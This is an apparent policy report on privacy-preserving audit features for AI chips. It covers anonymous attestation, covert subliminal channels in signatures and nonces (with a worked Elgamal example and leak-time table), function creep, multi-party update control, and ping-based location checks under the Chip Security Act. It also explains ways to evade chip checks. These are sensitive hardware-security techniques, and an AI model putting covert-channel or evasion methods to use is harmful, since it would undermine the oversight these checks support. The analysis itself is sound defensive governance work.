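A supervising program on the user's computer compared running software with "fingerprints" of protected software, which a server broadcast about once a week. If the user had no right to a protected program, the supervising program stopped it or slowed it down without reporting the violation. Rabin and Shasha compared this to a speed bump, which needs no police.

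The check was meant to stop users from sharing one purchase among many computers. Each computer stored its purchased rights in a table with a random 128-bit identifier. Every five to seven days, the computer sent this identifier to a "Guardian Center" and received a signed message that allowed it to continue. If two computers had copies of the same table, the centre would receive its identifier too often. After several early calls, the centre would cancel the identifier, and the software would stop on both computers.

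In Rabin and Shasha's design, the seller knew what it had sold but saw only a scrambled version of the table's identifier, while the centre knew the identifier but not what was in the table. Rabin and Shasha argued that the seller and the centre could not work out which purchases belonged to the same computer, even if they colluded.

For AI chips, this shows that an outsider can check for copying without learning anything about the work. The regular schedule also hid how much someone used the computer between calls. The main privacy weakness was the unchanging identifier, which meant the centre could link a table's calls for years. Tokens like those of Camenisch and colleagues would prevent this linking.

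But Shield would not show a regulator whether someone had tampered with the enforcement. The design assumed that owners could not alter the supervising program or its clock, and the calls checked only for duplicates. Rabin and Shasha considered it an advantage that the system could hide "even whether you cheat". A software company might accept not knowing whether a user had cheated if piracy became unprofitable, but a regulator looking for a forbidden training run would not.

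They also expected trouble getting the system adopted. Customers might prefer a computer without it, so no manufacturer had a clear reason to be the first to include it. They thought legislation might be necessary.

### Penrose and the cost of private reporting

*Penrose* gives modern overhead figures for anonymous reporting from GPUs, although it is meant for chip designers rather than regulators. Each GPU measures one in every 10,000 kernels and records how many results fall into each range of a histogram. It encrypts the histogram and sends it to an aggregation server through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.

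With this encryption, multiplying two encrypted counts gives an encryption of their sum, so the server can combine thousands of histograms without reading any of them. The chip designer, who holds the decryption key, receives only the total.

In tests on Nvidia A100 GPUs with 154 AI applications, the measurements slowed programs by 0.045 per cent on average, and by up to 7 per cent for short ones. Encrypting a histogram took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and each GPU would need to do this about once every 50 minutes. For 100,000 GPUs, the aggregation server would need to process 33 histograms a second, and an ordinary server processed 8,075. The system would cost an estimated 6 cents per GPU per year. The researchers ran the whole system on only 32 GPUs and simulated the larger deployment, but the spare capacity is so large that cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

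The privacy also requires that the aggregation server and the designer do not collude, and that many users take part. The server can still recognise public applications, because it can compute their fingerprints itself. Developers of private applications can add a secret value to disguise the fingerprint.

*Penrose* also assumes that participants are honest. A malicious owner could send false histograms, and nobody would notice a GPU that sent nothing. The proposed remedies include the H100's attestation, which would identify the chip again, and anonymous schemes such as EPID, which would not. The system as built includes none of them. *Penrose* therefore shows that GPUs can report anonymously with little overhead, but not that this reporting can detect tampering.

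### How big is the crowd?

An anonymous signature hides the device that made it among all the devices that could have. For a laptop, that group may include millions of devices. Large AI clusters belong to few organisations, so even a group of many chips may have few owners.

Suppose 50,000 chips of one model share a public key. One company owns 40,000 of them, and nine others own the remaining 10,000. If every chip attests once a day, each signature has an 80 per cent chance of coming from the large company. If the daily total falls from 50,000 to 12,000, 38,000 chips have stopped attesting. The smaller owners have only 10,000 chips between them, so an outsider can work out that the large company has shut down at least 28,000, without identifying the source of any signature.

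Putting more chips in a group makes each one slightly harder to identify. A chip maker could use one public key for several models and generations, but a verifier needs to know a chip's model to judge whether its firmware is correct, and this narrows the group to chips of that model. Differences in firmware version divide it further.

Other records may identify the owner anyway. Shield relied on anonymising networks and digital cash to hide buyers, and *Penrose* relies on Tor. But a company that buys 10,000 GPUs leaves invoices, delivery records and a contract with the seller, and Nvidia's attestation services already require a key tied to an account. A data centre could send its attestations through Tor, but many companies probably wouldn't allow that from their most sensitive machines.

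A regulator also has reasons to insist on knowing the owner. To notice that two of a company's 1,600 chips have failed to respond, it has to know which responses came from that company. If all owners responded anonymously, it would see only that two chips somewhere in the world were missing, which happens whenever a server breaks down. For most governance purposes, then, the owner would have to log in under its own name, and the regulator could tell which company a response came from but not which of its chips sent it.

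Anonymous signatures would still keep serial numbers that could be matched against resale or repair records out of a leaked database, and they would prevent anyone from following one chip through several owners. Small owners would gain more if they could respond through a shared service that passed on only the combined results. But large AI developers have most to fear from revealing how many chips they have and when they use them, and anonymous signatures do little to hide either.

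### Do any AI chips support this?

In the attestation process that Gu and colleagues traced, each Nvidia H100 reveals which chip it is when it proves it is untampered. It is less clear whether other makers' AI accelerators can prove this without identifying themselves.

Intel says EPID is present in billions of devices, but the company has stopped using it to attest Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its technology for protected areas inside a processor. Intel's server processors dropped EPID with the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips, and on 2 April 2025 Intel closed the service that checked EPID signatures for SGX. Newer products use ordinary digital signatures instead.

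According to Intel, data-centre customers preferred the newer method because it gave them more control and reduced their dependence on Intel's infrastructure, reasons that had little to do with the cryptography. A company that checks its own servers already knows which machines it owns, so it gains nothing from hiding their identities. If an outside authority checked the servers, the same company might value anonymity more, but a chip maker would have to build it in before selling the chips.

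## What stops a narrow reporting channel from carrying more?

An anonymous proof consists mostly of random-looking numbers. These hide which chip sent them, but they also stop the owner from checking what the chip has sent. A chip's designer could use them as a covert channel, hiding extra information in a message that appears to carry only what everyone agreed to. An authority could also openly demand more data, either in a later update or as a condition of the next licence. Engineers can block most hidden data, but limits on open demands depend mainly on law and politics.

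### Counting missiles without locating them

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this kind of covert channel while working on arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a system to show the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles, without showing which ones. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that each message would have needed a digital signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. He realised that such signatures could carry hidden data. Ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a Soviet planner who knew which silos were full could target only those.

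It is unclear how serious the danger was in practice. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the US National Security Agency (NSA) thought the method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent. The mathematics holds even if the history is wrong. Simmons wrote his detailed account about 20 years after the discovery, partly from notes he no longer understood, and a reader of the site doubts its version of the treaty background.

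*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a sensor that one state places in another to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring state had to know that each message came from its sensor. The host state had to read every message to confirm that it contained only the agreed data. If both sides used one shared key, the host could forge messages with it, so the host would have to wait for the key until after each message had been sent and trust the other side in the meantime. Public-key cryptography removed the wait, because the host could hold a key that read messages but could not create them.

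Letting the host decrypt the sensor's messages was still not enough. Suppose two different encrypted messages both decrypt to "no explosion". The host sees the result it expected either way, but a recipient who can tell the two versions apart learns one extra bit. With 1,024 versions, the sensor could send ten extra bits. So the host needs to be able to read the message and also to know that the sensor had no choice about how to write it.

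Many digital signatures offer such a choice, because the signer picks a new random number each time. Simmons showed how to exploit this in a scheme by Taher Elgamal, which small numbers can illustrate. Everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. A chip has the secret key 3 and publishes 5³, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. It wants to sign the message 8 and hide the number 7:

1. The chip uses 7 in place of a random number and computes 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 17.
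2. It finds a number y for which 3 × 17 + 7 × y equals 8, ignoring multiples of 22. The answer is 19, so the signature is (17, 19).
3. Anyone can confirm that 10¹⁷ × 17¹⁹ leaves the same remainder as 5⁸, which is 16. The signature is valid.
4. A recipient who knows the secret key solves the equation in step 2 for the hidden number and gets 7.

At realistic sizes, nobody without the secret key can distinguish the hidden number from a random one, and the hidden number can be as long as the message itself. The US government's Digital Signature Algorithm descends from Elgamal's scheme and can carry a hidden number in the same way. The recipient must know the chip's secret key, so for an AI chip the most likely recipients are a chip maker that kept copies of the keys it installed and anyone who stole them.

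### How much fits in a nonce?

Random nonces can hide more data than signatures can, because a dishonest designer can choose every bit. In Petrie's off-switch design, a chip with 10,000 security blocks sends 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each at every renewal, or 160 kilobytes. Petrie's own figure of about 10 kilobytes is closer to what 1,000 blocks would send. A block designed to steal data could encrypt the data and send the result as its nonce. Encrypted data look random, so the owner could not detect the theft with statistical tests.

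The table shows how long 100,000 chips would take to leak a one-terabyte model if each sent two messages a day and used all the room available.

| What each message contains | Hidden capacity | Time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random nonces | 160 kilobytes | 31 days |
| 1,000 random nonces | 16 kilobytes | 10 months |
| One signature with a 256-bit random number | 32 bytes | About 430 years |
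| A pass or a fail | 1 bit | About 110,000 years |
| A number the owner can predict | None | Never |

A slow channel can still do harm, because some secrets are short. A single signature could carry the 256-bit key to an encrypted model, and a thief could then copy the encrypted file by another route. A 40-bit serial number, enough to label a trillion chips, could fit in a single nonce, which would undo the anonymity that random nonces were meant to provide.

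The capacity matters most at isolated sites, where the nonces may be the only data that leave. A connected data centre could leak data much faster in other ways. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, thought an operator could hide 40 megabits a second in its models' answers. A thief would also need to have altered the security blocks before the chip left the factory, because those blocks are fixed circuits. Petrie still makes preventing secret data theft one of the design's security goals.

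### Predictable numbers and shared randomness

Replacing each random nonce with a block ID and a counter closes the channel. If block 4,071 used licence 212 yesterday, its next request must contain "4,071, 213", and the owner can block anything else. Petrie estimates that storing the count for five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 one-time fuses in each block. But the fixed ID identifies the chip, and the counter reveals how many licences it has used. Encrypting the two numbers would hide them from eavesdroppers, but the owner would again be unable to read the request.

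Anonymous signatures have the same problem. In Ge and Tate's scheme, the chip generates a secret random number for each signature so that nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. A rigged chip could instead use a number that carries a message.

One way to stop the channel from carrying more is to let the owner contribute to the randomness. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed making the host country an "active warden", which alters outgoing messages without invalidating the proof that they are authentic. In one version, the sender commits to a random number, the warden supplies another, and the sender must use a combination of both.

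A security block could generate its nonces jointly with the owner. Suppose a block has been programmed to send 1011 covertly. It must first give the owner a sealed commitment to that number. The owner replies with a random number, 0110. The block compares the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and gets 1101. It then opens the commitment so that the owner can check the result, and the owner forwards only 1101 to the authorizer. The block can't steer the result because it committed before seeing the owner's number, and the owner can't force the block to reuse an old nonce because the owner had to choose a number before seeing the block's.

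This would require more circuitry in every block and an extra exchange at each renewal. It also leaves a small gap, since a block can stop the exchange depending on the result. Desmedt accepted such a gap in his scheme because the warden would notice when an exchange stopped. An owner could likewise investigate a block that kept failing.

Data can also travel to the chip. A verifier's nonce looks random to the owner, but might contain an instruction that activates a hidden function. Desmedt blocks this channel by having the warden also help choose the nonce.

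### What can the owner inspect?

A chip's nonces pass through its owner on their way to the authorizer, so the owner is well placed to check them. The owner can confirm that the chip sends exactly the right number of bytes. Desmedt warned that tiny variations in timing could carry a message even if the contents were clean. The owner can remove anything hidden this way by holding every message until a fixed hour.

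A fixed format helps prevent a chip from sending hidden data when the owner knows what each field should contain. The hashes in an Nvidia attestation report must match published values, so a chip that hid data there would fail the check. Measured values, such as temperature or operations completed, are less predictable, and a chip could hide data in their last few digits. Rounding these values removes most of the space for hidden data.

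Publishing the design would let buyers look for hidden functions before purchase. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing only the enforcement mechanism, because chip makers fear that a full design would help competitors and attackers. But experts can miss a flaw in a published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two public encryption standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. They recommend that rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other.

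If the states can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors produced identical output. Neither processor could then add hidden data without causing a mismatch. Random nonces would need a shared source, though, because two independent generators would produce different values. Aarne and Petrie imagine the duplication raising the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

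Someone also has to check that the factory built the published design. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 1 per cent of a large batch contained an altered circuit, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. But if a spy had altered only ten chips in a batch of 100,000, the chance would be 3 per cent. Such audits therefore work much better against a backdoor in every chip than against a few altered chips meant for one customer. O'Gara and colleagues add that modern chips are so complex that defenders may struggle to find a malicious circuit even when they are looking at it.

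#### A device that only says yes or no

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they try to confirm that an object is a warhead. Detailed measurements of its radiation could reveal its design. Engineers have therefore built "information barriers", closed devices that take the measurement, compare it with agreed criteria, and show only a green or red light.

A similar device in a data centre could collect full attestation reports from 1,600 chips, check them, and show a regulator one green light if they all passed. The serial numbers, signatures and nonces would stay inside the device. A rigged device could still leak information by showing false failures, but each one would start an investigation that the owner would know about.

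The owner must be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit the reports, and the regulator must be sure that it doesn't show green regardless of what they contain. The usual approach in arms control is to build several identical devices and choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If the device they use then stays with the owner, an inspector can't carry away any data stored on it.

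A green light helps only an inspector who is there to see it. To report remotely, the device would have to sign its verdict, which could reopen the covert channel that Simmons found. Some signature schemes avoid this by allowing exactly one valid signature for each message.

Limiting a device to yes-or-no answers protects the owner only while someone also prevents the regulator from changing the question. A regulator who could choose a new threshold each time might ask whether the owner's total computing was above half the maximum, then above a quarter or three-quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer would halve the possible range, so 20 answers could identify one value out of 2²⁰, or about a million.

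### Why a small channel might grow

Function creep is the later use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The argument that audit features invite it is that they make reporting easier to expand. Today, a government that wants AI chips to report on their use would need new hardware, which could take up to eight years to develop and get into enough chips, according to the estimate that Ansari repeats. Once chips have identities, compulsory updates and a route for sending reports, the government would need only new firmware and perhaps a few weeks.

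Each new demand could also look minor. Suppose a chip attests to its firmware once a day. Adding its total operations would take another eight bytes, and adding a hash of the program it was running would take 32. Officials could justify each addition by pointing to a recent incident and to the data that owners already provide. An owner would have to decide whether objecting to a few more bytes was worth the risk of losing its licence.

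In *The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement* (2004), Erickson and Mulligan called copy protection "just the first wave" of technologies that would enforce wider organisational and public policies. Their technical reason was that the same software can apply two kinds of rule. An authorization rule determines what a user may do, while an obligation rule requires an action, such as making a log entry, when something happens. A chip that can block a job above a certain size could therefore report the job with only a small change to the rule.

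They also describe how an expired permission can lead to reporting. If the user's computer has no current rule for an action, it sends details of the request, including the context of use, to a licence server. An offline licence for an AI chip could work this way, though it doesn't have to. In discussing early proposals for chip governance, Rohlf (2024) already assumes that licensed chips would report their usage to whoever granted the licence.

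The evidence from copy protection is mixed. By 2004, similar systems had spread to businesses, which used them to control company documents and protect private data. But those businesses were mostly applying the technology to their own information, which is different from a government extending its reach.

Singapore's TraceTogether is a closer example. The government introduced this phone-based system in 2020 to trace contacts of people with Covid-19, and ministers said it would have no other use. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could obtain the data under an existing criminal law. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. Police use of the data required no change to the technology, and the ministers' assurance had not overridden the existing law.

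#### The Clipper chip

Critics of hardware controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Each chip had a unique key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During every call, the chip sent an extra field containing its identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. With legal authority, investigators could obtain both halves of the chip's key and listen in.

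The extra field was a narrow reporting channel that served neither side well. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge it. Its checksum had only 16 bits, so a random forgery would pass about once in 65,536 attempts, and a computer could keep trying until one did. The forger could then encrypt calls without leaving investigators a usable key.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia uses the Clipper chip to argue against any built-in control that others could operate without the user's knowledge and consent. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but the security concern is legitimate, because anyone who steals the authority's keys gains the same control over the chips.

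Clipper is weaker evidence of function creep, because government access was its purpose from the start and the public rejected it before officials had much chance to extend it. Critics did fear that the government would later make the voluntary scheme compulsory. Clipper shows more clearly that people may refuse a system because of what it could do, even if its present rules are narrow.

#### The trusted-computing debate

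A decade later, computer makers began adding TPMs to ordinary PCs, and the argument moved to remote attestation. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned that it would shift control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the rules. Software companies could use it to lock customers in, and courts or governments could order the deletion of documents they disliked.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted to keep the security benefits without that shift. His proposal, "owner override", would let someone physically at the computer make it attest to any configuration they chose, including a false one. Owners could still use attestation to detect malicious software that had altered their machines. But websites could no longer use it to dictate what software visitors ran, because the attestation might be false.

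Owner override would defeat an audit feature for AI chips, because the owner is the party under suspicion. Letting owners refuse to answer is more compatible with auditing, because the verifier could still trust every answer it received. Aarne and Petrie would let owners know exactly what they are proving and refuse any request, for example because it is illegal.

Anderson's worst predictions have not come true on PCs, where TPMs mostly protect disk encryption and logins. But some online games now will not run on certain PCs unless a TPM is active. This is a mild form of the pressure he described, because a component people acquired for their own security is now required to use someone else's service.

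O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a regulator with too much access to information about chips, and too much power to restrict them, would itself be a risk. They take this point from work co-written by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy.

### Which safeguards would bind a future government?

A safeguard binds a future government only if that government can't remove it alone. Requiring several parties to sign each update comes closest to meeting this condition. In the design that Aarne and Petrie favour, the factory sets each chip to accept an update only if every major state or bloc in the agreement has signed it, so a new government in one country could not add a reporting rule by itself.

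A system that requires only some of the signatures protects less. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four votes to stop the others from imposing a rule on its chips. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason.

If updates expire, a state with a veto could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next one, and might demand data in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group extend the current update without changing its rules. A state could then reject a new reporting demand without stopping the chips.

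Multi-party signatures protect states from one another better than they protect companies from states. Rival governments would probably veto an update that exposed military computing, but they might all want one that revealed more about companies in their own countries. A government could also bypass the chip by legally requiring data centres to install separate monitoring software.

The protection lasts only as long as the chips, which O'Gara and colleagues assume remain in use for about three years. A government with power over the manufacturer could order the next generation to accept its signature alone. Davidad would let the signatories change by agreement, so that one country could start the system and others could join, but whoever controls the system at the start would have to approve the loss of that control.

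A ban on forced updates would constrain a future government more. If owners could decline any update, they would accept only those that gave them new freedoms, and nobody could add a reporting requirement. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet. But authorities also could not repair a security flaw or tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

#### Laws and limits on scope

O'Gara and colleagues, like Aarne and Petrie, suggest legal limits on these powers, perhaps in a constitution. Courts can enforce a statute against officials, but a later legislature can usually repeal it by a simple majority, while a constitutional limit is harder to remove. An executive order offers the least security, as the quick revocation of Executive Order 14110 showed. None of these gives much protection to owners abroad. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes US tracking and remote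 disabling of chips as "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", and foreign owners would have no vote on how that actor used it.

The exact wording of a limit matters. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* presents a clause in the proposed US bill of that name, which deals with checking where chips are, as a prohibition on kill switches. Under the wording it cites, however, the bill only may not be construed as requiring one. That would stop an agency from using this bill to demand a kill switch, but it would not prevent a later law from doing so. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), the bill also called for an assessment of mechanisms to stop unauthorised use.

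Limiting the hardware to specialised AI chips protects most people's devices. A future government can't make a phone use a security processor it doesn't contain. But the government can change the requirements for new products, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that controls may have to cover cheaper hardware if it becomes capable of training dangerous models. The limit also doesn't protect people whose conversations with AI systems run on the covered chips.

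Owner consent depends heavily on the authority's restraint, because an owner has little real choice if the chip stops working when they refuse a request. Consent still prevents secret expansion of reporting, since an owner who must approve each disclosure will know when the demands have grown and can complain or go to court. Davidad's requirement that authorities publish the rules would also make an expansion visible, but would not stop it.

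#### Does local enforcement already carry this risk?

Defenders of audit features can reply that local enforcement is already open to function creep if the firmware can be updated, because whoever controls the updates could add a reporting rule to any chip.

The reply is persuasive for a chip on a server with an internet connection, because the chip can already send data and the power to force updates matters more than the daily attestation. Even so, an audit feature adds a registry that links chips to owners, an office that expects their reports, and a legal duty to answer. Without the audit feature, a government that wanted more data would have to create all three.

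The argument that new firmware could make a chip report more is much less persuasive for a chip that receives updates and licences by broadcast and sits behind a data diode. The firmware could generate a report, but the report could not get out until someone changed the wiring. The owner would have to do that or let someone in to do it, so the authority could not start collecting more data in secret.

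## What has the dispute over chip location checks shown?

Location checks have come closer to becoming law than any other audit feature proposed for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some way to detect illegal diversion. In December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to include it in the annual defence bill. The dispute over the Act shows how chip makers, buyers and governments react when an audit feature might become compulsory.

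The bill is a response to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

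### How a ping limits where a chip can be

GPS is poorly suited to the task. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner could feed the chip false ones, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Ping-based location verification measures a delay instead:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
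2. The chip signs the nonce with its device identity key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The server multiplies half the delay by the speed of the signal, which gives the chip's greatest possible distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, it had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A 10-millisecond reply would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A 25-millisecond reply would not rule it out, because the limit would then be 2,500 km.

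Most errors make the chip look further away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and a chip that takes 2 milliseconds to sign its reply adds 200 km to the maximum distance. A smuggler can also add delay, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

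IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. The imprecision also protects owners, because a chip known only to be within 1,000 km of Singapore could be in any of several countries. More servers would narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. A server in the same city might get a reply in 1 millisecond, which would place the chip within 100 km. The verifier can therefore choose how much it learns by choosing where to put its servers. CNAS (2025) suggests software that lets an owner prove only that a chip is not in China.

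### What a location check discloses

| Kind | What a ping discloses |
|---|---|
| Identity | The exact chip, through its signature |
| Location | A greatest distance from each server, and a network address |
| Time | That the chip was on and connected when it replied |
| Amount | Nothing from one reply, but many replies show the size of a fleet |
| Content | Nothing |

A ping reveals little more than the network address and time that an online attestation already discloses, but it makes the location much harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the method does not reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

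Anonymous replies would have the same weakness as anonymous licence requests, because the verifier could not tell whether the chips near Singapore were the ones supposed to be there. IAPS therefore suggests combining the checks with a central chip registry.

Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips. In an ordinary month 2,000 fail to reply because they are broken, unplugged or in storage, and another 300 fail to reply because they have been smuggled. Only 13 per cent of the silent chips are smuggled, so silence alone is weak evidence of smuggling. But if the registry shows that all 300 belonged to one site with 400 chips, investigators can easily identify that site. The check is useful because the registry links each chip to its owner and an address, and these links are also the most sensitive part of the system.

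The ping-based option in the Chip Security Act would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The verifier would learn about restarts, as it would with licences for random nonces. A check on a fixed day each month would reveal less and might catch nearly as much smuggling, because a smuggler is unlikely to bring a chip back every month for it.

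As with attestation, a smuggler can keep the chip offline or extract its key. A computer near the landmark server could then use the extracted key to answer for the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. It would make a chip's identity harder to copy, but it could also make the chip permanently recognisable, even if its maker later adopted anonymous signatures.

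### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes and criticises that version.

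Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The requirement would apply only as far as practicable, and only to techniques that are feasible at enactment.

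The word "mechanism" is misleading because the definition covers physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware. Newsroom America lists three options, which are facility inspections, company attestations and pings. Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of the permitted methods, which the Commerce Department would choose. A company attestation is presumably the company's own declaration of where its chips are, not a statement signed by a chip.

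| Method | What an outsider learns | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The exact address, the chips present that day and anything else the inspector sees | Move chips before or after the visit |
| Company attestation | Whatever the company declares | Make a false declaration |
| Ping | Which chip replied, when, and roughly where it is | Keep the chip offline or copy its key |

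An inspection reveals more about a site than a ping does, but only on the day of the visit. It also works in a data centre with no internet connection. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could hide the evidence. (Rehman, who has no legal training, presents this as a quick reading of the bill.)

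#### Who would hold the data?

Supporters play down the government's role, but the government could still obtain information about where chips are and who uses them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips had stayed in authorised places. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Senate version would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The bill as introduced in 2025 also allowed the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to require licence holders to supply the information.

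The government would learn little about honest owners if the rules required reports only of suspected diversion, but with a complete record it would know where every exported chip was and who was using it, even if the chips sent nothing except replies to pings. This choice may matter more to owners than the method of checking location.

#### Why geofencing is excluded

Under a clause quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, a feature that makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.

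A location check run by the chip itself is a form of local enforcement, and it could disclose less than the checks the bill permits. The chip could send a nonce to a landmark server, time the signed reply, and calculate whether it was close enough to keep working. The server would receive a network address but would not need to identify the chip, and nobody would need a list of chips and sites.

The bill's drafters included an audit feature but chose not to require the chip to enforce the rules itself, leaving enforcement to officials who act on reports. This protects owners from a chip that could stop working because of a fault, an attack or a foreign government's decision, but it relies on disclosure. Advocates of local enforcement wanted less disclosure and were willing to accept the risk that a chip could stop working.

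### The bill's status in December 2026

By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Supporters wanted to add three chip bills to the bill, including the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law.

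On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Leaders expected to release the combined text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing, but negotiators could still change its wording.

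### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment of location checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

They reviewed physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: pings, GPS and "topology", which estimates a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

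The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect for the money spent. Physical inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, because a suspicious ping does not prove that a chip was diverted and someone has to check in person.

The report describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a simple software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Cost per detected chip is also not enough to judge whether the system is worth having, because much of its value would come from smugglers who gave up or had to spend more. Feldgoise says the amount of smuggling it would deter is "unknowable".

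CSET's researchers conclude that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that the methods have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. A ping misses chips that stay offline. It also can't show who is using a chip, so it can't detect when a customer in China rents a GPU in Malaysia.

#### Who should run the servers?

The researchers recommend starting with a rule that lets each company choose a method, then allowing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, to require whichever works best. They are firmer about responsibility for reporting, saying that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

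Each choice would give the location records to a different organization. BIS could investigate directly, but a foreign owner would then be reporting to the US government. A chip designer such as Nvidia already has many of the sales records, but it would have to report its own customers and might lose sales as a result.

Questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, illustrate this conflict. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating after media reports raised further questions (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Even if Nvidia acted properly throughout, a seller is poorly placed to decide alone whether its customers are smuggling chips.

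CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers. This could also improve privacy if the operator told BIS only about chips that were in the wrong place or had stopped replying. Neither BIS nor Nvidia would then need a daily list of honest owners' chips.

But the operator would still hold the full records, and BIS could withdraw the operator's certification. An American company might see the operator as meaningfully separate from the government, while a Chinese or Gulf company might see it as answerable to Washington. Certification by several governments might reassure more buyers, but each government might then want access to the records.

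### How Nvidia's voluntary tool became compulsory

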